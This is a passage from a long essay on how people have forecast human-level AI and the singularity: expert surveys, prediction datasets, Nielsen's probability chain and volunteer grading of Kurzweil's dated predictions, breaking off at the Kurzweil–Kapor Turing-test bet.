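Some people dismiss the singularity because it sounds silly. Anissimov and Mijic, in *Thinking About the Future*, part of a series on the singularity for the magazine GOOD, call this "absurdity bias". They compare these people to those who reject evolution because they find the idea of an ape-like ancestor ridiculous. They complain just as strongly about futurists who make bold predictions to attract attention and never have to answer for them.

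An idea's absurdity and its availability can bias predictions in opposite directions. Jet packs, for example, are easy to picture but sound silly. Science fiction gives people vivid examples of the singularity, but Popular Science uses the association with science fiction as a reason to dismiss it. So knowing only that someone's view of AI came mostly from films, we could not tell whether they would expect it too early or too late.

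### Does a bias make the forecast wrong?

Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2029. A well-informed friend says she is certain of it, so you raise your estimate to 50. You then learn that her certainty comes entirely from films. You should go back to 30, because her opinion is no longer evidence. You have no reason to go below 30, since the films don't make human-level AI any less likely. Rejecting a belief as false because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

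Pinker's argument therefore works well against someone whose only evidence is a vivid picture. It works much less well against Kurzweil, who offered a chart of 49 machines and a series of multiplications. Anyone can check his forecast of computing prices without a theory about his state of mind, and measurements showed that prices fell more slowly than he expected.

The heuristic could still have influenced the parts of the calculation that depended on judgement. Kurzweil had to decide how long the software would take and how much machine intelligence would amount to a singularity, and he could not get either from his chart. A person who had spent decades imagining intelligent machines might well find ten years for the software more plausible than fifty. But this is a guess, and a critic could make similar guesses about anyone who has thought about a subject for a long time.

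Expertise doesn't offer much protection against such errors. Tversky and Kahneman knew of no reason to think that stockbrokers, political analysts or research psychologists were less prone to them than doctors. Members of the League of Women Voters, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues chose as some of the best-informed people in town, did only slightly better than the students at choosing the more common of two causes of death.

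Since warnings didn't help in that study, telling forecasters about the availability heuristic probably won't improve their forecasts much. Making them write down every step may help more. Psychologists have found that people who had to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive then rated themselves as less assertive than people who had recalled twelve unassertive ones. Finding twelve examples is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that there aren't many. A forecaster who had to list twelve specific advances between today's systems and the singularity might similarly become less confident, though the difficulty wouldn't prove that the advances won't happen.

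### Examples that come easily to sceptics

Pinker, Popular Science and Brooks all doubted the singularity and made points that resemble the availability heuristic, but none of them named it. Strangely, it was Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky who named it, and both used it to argue that people take the dangers of the future too lightly.

Muehlhauser wrote that the availability heuristic leads people to think an AI is incredibly unlikely to wipe out humanity, because they have never seen it happen. Yudkowsky made the same point about human extinction in general. He pointed to research on flood plains, where residents tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Some refuse to buy insurance even when it is heavily subsidised.

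According to the original theory of the availability heuristic, people judge how likely a future event is by how easily they can think of a story that leads to it, so an event will seem impossible if they can't think of one. No machine has matched a person across the full range of intellectual tasks, so somebody who pays no attention to science fiction may find human-level AI very hard to imagine. They would then doubt it because of the same mental shortcut that makes a science fiction film fan confident it will happen.

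Sceptics also have plenty of memorable examples. Popular Science reports that the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do, and that in 1970 Minsky expected general intelligence in three to eight years. Articles about AI constantly repeat these famous failures. Like the famous names on the recording, they may seem more common than they are, relative to forecasts that were cautious, roughly right or too pessimistic.

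The same article quotes Naam, who reasoned in 2014 from the successes of the time. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Watson couldn't play chess or drive a car. He concluded that AI was not moving towards general intelligence at all and that researchers were only building better specialised systems. This fairly described the programs that anyone could name then, but they were a poor guide to future ones. Language models turned out to be much less specialised than any program on his list.

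One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments supports Kurzweil's complaint that people underestimate accelerating growth. They gave people five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to do the first few multiplications and guess the rest from those, so they fall far short when the total grows faster and faster. If progress in AI is accelerating, somebody who judges it from the last few years could make the same mistake.

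A sceptic who relies on old failures has better evidence, however, than a believer who relies on *The Terminator*. Simon and Minsky really did make those predictions, so even a biased memory of them contains some evidence. Skynet never existed, and a memory of the film provides almost no evidence about dates.

But failed forecasts are mainly evidence about forecasters. Experts have been confident and wrong, which is a good reason to distrust the next confident expert. Their failures are much weaker evidence about how much work remains, because an expert who predicts success every year will be wrong every year until the one in which the machine arrives. We also can't judge from two famous mistakes how often forecasters err or in which direction, because that requires collecting the forgotten forecasts too.

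## How much confidence surveys, past forecasts and probability estimates allow

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, both famous and forgotten. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used this collection to test whether experts can predict the date well.

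### Ninety-five dates

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the middle of any range, and if a forecaster named a year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, he used that year. He made no adjustment for predictions of AI slightly below or above human level, because the collection had about equal numbers of each.

The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, given in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert and 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing and that everyone should be far less certain about dates.

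The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. By 2012, only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed, which excludes a 1970 forecast for 2050. The failed predictions would therefore have tended to be for dates soon after they were made, even if the forecasters had been excellent.

Before they looked at the data, Armstrong and Sotala also had reasons to expect poor predictions. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task, can split it into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI for 2040 is predicting something that has never existed, and may wait decades for the answer. Forecasters can improve their chances by building a model or making interim predictions they can check, but many in the collection reported only a feeling.

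Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is work that mostly takes time and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video games usually come out near their announced dates, even though making them involves a lot of creative work. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture. A forecaster who goes straight from Moore's law to a date for AI is treating the whole problem as grind, and has to show that AI needs no new insights. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't show this.

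### An error in the spreadsheet

Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that Armstrong and Sotala misread a column in the published data. The data didn't record who was an expert, and the column recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. The entry "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, while experts who offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups, so it's not surprising that the groups looked alike.

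Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who work on AGI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, although some of the groups compared are very small. They may know something the others don't, or people who already think AGI is close may be more likely to choose that career. We can't tell these explanations apart from the data.

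Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, but argued that experts still looked like poor forecasters of AI. They disagreed widely, many had already been wrong, and the correction did not affect the psychological research on expertise. The disagreement alone is strong evidence, because if two experts name dates fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

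AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person from the collection, which left 65 entries. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares these public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later in about half of the comparisons, and about the same dates in the rest. A likely reason is that people with exciting views are keener to publish them. Someone who followed the debate in magazines would therefore have got a somewhat earlier date than someone who asked researchers at random.

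### How optimistic were the early researchers?

In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) found one period of great optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. He read histories of AI and looked up famous predictions in their original context to check critics' frequent claim that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines for as long as the field has existed. After that period, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow jobs.

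Some of the most famous quotations also look less extreme in context. When Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, he added that people would keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Minsky's prediction of general intelligence in three to eight years comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, and he denied having said it. The article contained mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky was optimistic, and had written in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

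The earliest known survey of experts gives a better idea of what the field thought. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About 27 per cent expected a machine with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer. These answers were much more cautious than the famous quotations but still too optimistic, since about 59 per cent of the respondents chose a period that had ended by 2022, and no such machine had appeared.

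Muehlhauser also found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in AI Impacts' collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People in the same circle read one another's work and share assumptions, so the collection contains far fewer independent opinions than entries.

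### Always the same distance away

After attending a conference on the singularity in 2011, Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, joked in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that "we are 10 years away ... and always will be." The data partly support him, although forecasters usually predict a wait longer than ten years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that people writing before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. However, most of the other predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so they can't show much about the long run.

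A forecast can be reasonable even if its date keeps moving back. Suppose human-level AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance that it arrives within the next twenty years is then always about 50 per cent, so a perfect forecaster would say "twenty years" every year until it came. But the chance of sixty years passing without success would be only one in eight. Sixty years of failure would therefore be a fairly good reason to think that the annual chance had been lower, though it wouldn't show that human-level AI would never arrive.

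Shermer was also suspicious of prophets who expect the great event in their own lifetimes. Others had claimed more specifically that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. If the claim were right, older people would also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and the predicted wait.

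### Asking researchers directly

Surveys avoid some of the bias in public statements because they also reach people who would never write an article about the singularity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys since 1972 about the arrival of human-level AI. Their results depend heavily on whom the organisers asked and what they asked about.

In 2006 the organisers of a conference marking fifty years of AI research asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people, 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years and another 41 per cent said never. Müller and Bostrom (2016) include these results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* as background to their own survey of 2012 and 2013, which produced much earlier dates.

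Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", avoiding the phrase "human-level". They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of such a machine by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

Only 170 of the 549 people invited to take part replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on AGI. Another 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised. Among the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and the median year they gave for a 50 per cent chance was 2050. The mean for all respondents was 2081, much later than their median, because a few people gave extremely distant years. Seven said the probability would never reach 50 per cent.

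The respondents also chose the research approaches they thought would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, with 48 per cent. Artificial neural networks got 40 per cent and large datasets 36 per cent. Language models later came from these two, so many of the experts were imagining a different route, though their dates may still prove accurate.

The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow such a machine within two years, and a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty. The most-cited authors were more doubtful, giving 5 and 50 per cent. So they thought a sudden intelligence explosion unlikely, but a gap like Kurzweil's sixteen years quite possible.

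Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought surveys like this one were misleading. In March 2016 he had the field's main American association send 193 of its fellows a single question, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never.

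Etzioni presented this as a refutation of Bostrom. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell disagreed in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, though Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. The two surveys are easier to reconcile than Etzioni suggested. He asked about superintelligence, while Müller and Bostrom's dates were for a machine that matches a typical worker. Someone who expected such a machine in 2050 would naturally say superintelligence was more than 25 years off. Etzioni also didn't ask for probabilities, so a person could tick that box while believing there was a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence sooner.

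### Two questions with one answer

Also in 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 352 replied. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2026 and a 50 per cent chance by 2062, according to a summary on the blog Slate Star Codex.

They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2139, 77 years later than for every task, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Individual answers also varied enormously. Some researchers were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it no more than a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

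The intelligence explosion is another example. Slate Star Codex estimated that about 40 per cent of respondents thought the argument for it was more likely right than wrong. Yet respondents' median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of matching them was only 10 per cent. Some may have imagined a slower explosion, or thought the argument sound without expecting its conclusion.

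AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a less direct method that Grace and her colleagues also tried. They asked each researcher what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their subfield had covered and how long that had taken. If a subfield had covered a fifth of the distance in twenty years, for example, the remaining four-fifths would take eighty more at the same pace. This method uses researchers' knowledge of the past, but it assumes that progress won't speed up, which Kurzweil disputes.

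In 2019 another team surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the respondents' combined date for an even chance had moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076. Language models were already improving quickly by 2019, though ChatGPT was not released until 2022.

### How the milestone forecasts fared

The 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey provide the best check on it, because some of the predicted dates have now passed. The respondents thought machines would outplay people at poker in about four years. They expected machines to write good high-school essays in ten years and a bestselling novel in 26, and to do original high-level mathematical research in nearly 50 and AI research in 80.

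Programs beat professional poker players earlier than forecast. One from Carnegie Mellon University beat four professionals at the two-player game in January 2017, and its successor beat professionals at a table of six in 2019. Chatbots were also writing respectable essays earlier than forecast, by 2023. In mathematics, models had solved several long-standing problems by 2026, about forty years ahead of the forecast if we count this as original research.

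Other milestones were late. In 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the list and found that machines still couldn't handle telephone banking as well as a person, which the median respondent had expected by 2022. It also judged that they couldn't yet translate as well as a fluent amateur, which had been forecast for the same year. Asterisk admits that such grading is hard and subjective. Current models probably meet the translation standard for widely spoken languages.

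Even if the medians were good, roughly half the milestones would come early and half late, so a mixture doesn't count against the forecasts. The size of the errors matters more. The respondents did well on several tasks that were a few years away, but their date for mathematics was apparently far too late, and their date for AI research was thirty years after that. Models don't yet do AI research by themselves, but they already do enough of it that the 2090s look like a strange central estimate.

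Slate Star Codex suggests that the researchers put their own job near the end because they knew how complicated it was. Writing a bestseller looks simpler to someone who has never tried. The respondents probably hadn't compared their answers, because they also put the automation of all jobs 125 years away, which would mean that some job they weren't asked about would take 45 years longer to automate than AI research.

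### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts mostly give earlier dates, but they still differ by more than twenty years. AI Impacts has repeated its survey of researchers several times. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of experts and publishes the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, whose figures here are from July 2026.

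| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' latest survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI on sale beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
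| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a version of the Turing test, does well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learns an old video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, does well on exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | 2032 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The panel's answers therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent, and the year with an even chance is later. A machine that merely matched an ordinary accountant or lawyer would not count as AGI for this forecast.

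The Metaculus questions are less demanding than the panel's definition of AGI in most ways, since a system could pass all the tests and still be unable to run a company. But the model car test requires physical skill, which the panel's definition leaves out, so a machine without that skill could meet the definition and fail the Metaculus test.

The people making the forecasts differ as much as the definitions. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and those who pick AGI may expect it sooner than others do, as people who make public statements about it tend to. But the site also scores its forecasters on questions about the next few months or years, which gives them the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought most experts lacked. It isn't clear how far skill at short-term questions carries over to AGI. The site's earliest date is less than two years away, so we'll soon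 find out whether it was too early.

### Nielsen's multiplication

In January 2011 the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen tried to work out how far reasonable people could disagree. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides the singularity into three events, following Vinge:

- A: people build a computer with at least human intelligence within 100 years.
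- B: such computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.
- C: this transforms the world so much that the human era ends.

C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. The probability of the singularity is therefore

P(C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B)

where P(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. This is a rule of arithmetic, like saying that if half of all students study science and a third of those study physics, then a sixth of all students study physics.

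Nielsen thought a sensible sceptic might put P(A) as low as 0.1 and a sensible enthusiast as high as 0.9. An estimate of 0.01 or 0.99 would require a deep understanding of human thought that he believed nobody had. He supported this with a 1960 experiment in which people said how sure they were that they could spell various words. When they were 100 per cent certain, they were right only 80 per cent of the time. He suggested that if people are that overconfident about spelling, they should be very careful with extreme probabilities about AI.

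He used the same range, 0.1 to 0.9, for P(B|A), and 0.2 to 0.9 for P(C|B). Multiplying the low figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent. Multiplying the high ones gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73 per cent. For someone with more moderate views, he suggested 0.2 to 0.8 for the first two steps and 0.3 to 0.8 for the last, which gives about 1 to 51 per cent.

These figures cover a century. If we spread the moderate probabilities evenly over it, about a third would fall before 2045, Kurzweil's date, so the chance of a singularity by then would be between 0.4 and 17 per cent. The even spread is only an illustration, but it shows that someone could take the singularity seriously and still think Kurzweil was probably wrong.

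One commenter asked whether this approach would give a respectable probability to anything we know little about, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen answered with Bertrand Russell's teapot, imagining it in orbit around Saturn. We can give it a tiny probability because we know a lot about the few spacecraft that have gone there, and their controllers would have noticed the extra weight. We had no comparable knowledge that ruled out human-level AI.

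### What happens if you split a step?

Another commenter pointed out that the answer depends on how many steps you count. If we split the last step into the machines taking an interest in the physical world and then transforming it, and give each part Nielsen's cautious range of 0.2 to 0.9, the whole step has a range of 0.04 to 0.81. The estimated probability of the singularity then falls from 0.2–73 per cent to 0.04–66 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

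The effect becomes absurd with more steps. The commenter listed a chain of about eight, including the invention of the software, the continued improvement of hardware and somebody's willingness to let the program run long enough. If each step has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying them gives the singularity a chance of between one in a hundred million and 43 per cent.

Nielsen replied that splitting a step can't change its true probability, so the probabilities of the parts must multiply to the original figure. If they don't, the forecaster has got at least one probability wrong. If a sceptic puts four steps between building an intelligent machine and letting it operate freely, and gives each a probability of one half, the sceptic is claiming a 94 per cent chance that people will keep such machines locked up once they exist. Nielsen thought this ridiculous, because hardly any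 important technology has stayed locked up for long. The sceptic should therefore raise the four probabilities.

Nielsen was right about the arithmetic, but he concedes in his reply that we can't give every uncertain step a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The commenter had calculated that if a step has a probability of at least 0.1 and we split it into three equally likely parts, each part must have a probability of at least 0.46. If the step has a probability of 0.9, each part needs nearly 0.97, which Nielsen's rule would treat as overconfident. His ranges therefore depend partly on his decision to use three steps. Three is a reasonable choice for the singularity because people dispute those three claims separately, but someone who preferred two or five would get different limits.

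A third commenter doubted that breaking the question up helps. People asked for the probability of an event, and then for the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, will probably give answers that don't agree. The 77-year difference in the 2016 survey shows how inconsistent experts can be even without any multiplication. The best use of Nielsen's formula may be to expose such conflicts. Someone who gives the singularity a 1 per cent chance, but each of the three steps a 50 per cent chance, has to change at least one of these estimates, because multiplying the three steps gives 12.5 per cent.

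### Making room for being wrong

In *The Odds On AI*, the physicist Aguirre (2015) gave some of the lowest probabilities in Edge's collection, about 1 per cent for AGI within ten years and 10 per cent within thirty. He suspected that reproducing human intelligence would take nearly as much computation as evolution had used, and that that much computation would be out of reach for many decades even if Moore's law continued.

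If Aguirre's analysis was right, AGI in the next few decades was practically impossible. He therefore based his estimates on the chance that his analysis was wrong, multiplied by a probability closer to what other experts believed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave about a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2040. If Aguirre had a similar figure in mind for 2045, his estimate of 10 per cent means that he put the chance of being wrong at about one in five. The first ten years have passed without AGI, but that hardly tests his forecast, which gave it only a 1 per cent chance in that time.

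In the same collection, Bostrom wrote in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that there was little information about how far off superintelligence was, and that people should therefore spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. Doing so leaves room for an early arrival, though it is sometimes mistaken for a belief that superintelligence is far away. Someone who claims to know almost nothing about the date might spread an 80 per cent chance evenly over the hundred years after 2015. Each decade would then get 8 per cent, and the first three together would get 24 per cent, more than twice the probability that Aguirre gave AGI.

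Muehlhauser noticed that scientists often made the opposite mistake. In *Overconfident Pessimism*, he describes talking with some scientists who agreed that the future is very hard to predict, then immediately said that a particular technology was more than fifty years away. But if you know very little about when a technology will arrive, you can't confidently rule out its arrival within fifty years.

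Muehlhauser gives some famous examples. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later, and one produced electricity nine years after that. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Muehlhauser blames the mistake Yudkowsky saw in Aaronson's forecast, which is to treat not knowing how to do something as evidence that it's far off.

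Shermer's article has a similar problem. Apart from his joke, his serious opinion was that AI was centuries from matching human intelligence, mainly because neuroscientists had a complete wiring map of a roundworm and still didn't know how it "thinks". Like Allen and Greaves, he assumed that understanding has to come first. Even if it does, nobody could estimate the number of centuries from the roundworm example.

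Muehlhauser also suspected a double standard. Predicting that AI won't arrive soon is a confident forecast, but it feels as scientifically cautious as merely doubting that it will. One of his readers compared this to keeping a serious face. A scientist looks like a naive enthusiast if an optimistic forecast fails, but loses very little if a pessimistic one does.

Other readers objected that the examples were cherry-picked. They come to mind easily, as do the failed predictions that sceptics cite, but nobody collects the unremarkable predictions of pessimists who were right, such as those about flying cars. Some technologies also look close when they are close, as the moon landing did in 1964. Confident pessimism is sometimes justified too. Physicists can explain exactly why nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, although no such explanation rules out human-level AI.

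Muehlhauser later withdrew part of his criticism. He had called the scientists overconfident, but he added a note admitting that he couldn't tell without knowing how their other predictions had turned out. A person who gives something a 90 per cent chance should be wrong one time in ten, so a single failure or a single optimistic forecast proves little.

When people give a range that they are 80 per cent sure contains the right answer, it does so only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman raised this to nearly 60 per cent by asking for the low and high ends separately, which made people think of different reasons for each, though the ranges were still too narrow. To correct for overconfidence about the date of human-level AI, forecasters could first explain how it could arrive surprisingly soon and then, as a separate exercise, how it could take surprisingly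 long.

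## How dated predictions from both sides compare with events

Muehlhauser had no record of his scientists' other predictions, so he couldn't tell whether they were overconfident. Kurzweil and Brooks have each published a long list of dated predictions, and people can now check some of them because their dates have passed.

Grading a prediction fairly requires a date, a checkable outcome, a judge with no stake in the result, and a baseline, meaning the score someone without special insight would get. A forecast that it will rain in London next year has a date and a checkable outcome, but it shows no insight because anyone could make it and be right.

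Stuart Armstrong, whose 2012 study with Sotala collected predictions about AI, also organised volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* gives his instructions. Volunteers had to ask whether someone who believed a prediction in 1999 could have profited from it, decide what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader at the time, and give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. Armstrong gave him two extra years, until 2011. He also told the volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions, so their scores measure accuracy without comparing it to a baseline.

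### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counts 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rates 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. "Essentially correct" means that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent.

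| Who graded | Year predicted | Number of predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil rated his remaining 12 per cent "partially correct", while the volunteers couldn't decide about a tenth of theirs. The nine volunteers made 531 judgements, taking the predictions in random order. The second group could choose which predictions to grade, so its result is less reliable. In *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, Armstrong concludes that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

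Kurzweil rated 78 per cent of his predictions entirely correct, while the nine volunteers judged only 27 per cent to be fully true. Predictions that came true late don't explain the gap, because Armstrong allowed two extra years, roughly the same allowance Kurzweil gave himself. Some volunteers may not have known about the newest gadgets, but Kurzweil was also generous to himself. He cited a jacket with pockets for gadgets as evidence that people commonly had computers embedded in their clothing. He also suggested counting each core of a processor as a separate computer when he checked whether a typical person carried a dozen computers.

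The volunteers weren't perfectly neutral either, since Armstrong recruited them from Less Wrong, a forum where people often discuss AI, and from an online futurology group. We might expect such people to judge Kurzweil more kindly than the general public would, which makes their low marks more convincing. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. For example, Kurzweil predicted that computing would bring continued economic expansion, but 2009 was a year of deep recession.

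Even the number of predictions is a matter of judgement. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 in the same book and gave himself a score of 94 per cent. By October he had counted 147 and lowered his score to 86 per cent. Armstrong divided the text into 172 predictions.

### One prediction, two readings

In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie shows how much vague wording can affect a prediction's score. His main example is from Kurzweil's February 2005 talk: "By 2010 computers will disappear." Kurzweil explained that they would be so small that they would be in people's clothes and surroundings, and that devices would write images directly onto the retina to produce a fully immersive virtual world.

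Taken literally, the prediction was false, since people were still looking at laptops and phones in 2010. Rennie then considers a looser reading, in which small devices take over many of a desktop computer's jobs. Smartphones and tablets had done that by 2010. But BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, so on this reading the prediction was trivial, because it had largely come true before Kurzweil made it.

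Rennie also questions one of Kurzweil's most celebrated successes, his 1990 forecast that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of information. By 1987, the French were already using almost three million terminals of their national Minitel system to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 is easier to grade, because it contains no word like "common" that needs interpreting. It came true in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the champion.

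Armstrong's volunteers also encountered the baseline problem. One marked "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false, and the next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true. The second is only worth predicting if you believe the first, yet together they give Kurzweil a score of 50 per cent. Another reader pointed out that many of the predictions depend on computers getting faster, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A list of 147 such predictions therefore provides far fewer than 147 independent tests.

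Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were quite specific. But he had no way to calculate what chance would give. One reader suggested asking non-experts in advance which of a forecaster's predictions they agree with, then checking ten years later who did better. Nobody had done this in 1999, so we don't know how close an ordinary well-informed person would have come to Kurzweil's 42 per cent.

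### Worse results for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true and 52 per cent plainly false. They all agreed on five predictions, marking each one false. Nearly all of these involved virtual reality. For example, Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images sent straight to the eye.

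The prediction they considered most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The next, more impressive for 1999, was that people would use almost unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue, with databases recording practically every move a person made.

Kurzweil also predicted that in 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in today's money would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an expensive Apple computer that managed 11 trillion, and puts the shortfall at a factor of about a thousand. Graphics cards would have been a fairer comparison because they are better suited to AI. A top gaming card of the time cost about $1,200 and could do roughly 100 trillion simple calculations per second, so $6,000 worth would still have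 fallen short by a factor of about 40.

Kurzweil may be right about what will happen but expect it too soon. If the predictions he made in 1999 run ten years late, most of those for 2019 should be true by 2029, and human-level AI, which he predicted for 2029, would arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, those dates become 2039 and 2059.

Kurzweil's predictions don't all seem to be late by the same amount. A reader who had followed them since 2010 thought he was far too optimistic about hardware and biology but considerably more accurate about software. Good speech recognition and machine translation had arrived only a few years before 2019, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending the trends of the time. If that's right, Kurzweil's poor average for 2019 may make his most important prediction, which is mainly about software,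 look less likely than it is.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

A bet that Kurzweil made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor avoids most of these problems. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives the terms and both men's arguments. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

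Turing left the details of his test vague, so Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send a representative, and the two of them choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges text messages with each foil and with the machine for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the machine may invent life stories.

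The machine has to meet two conditions:

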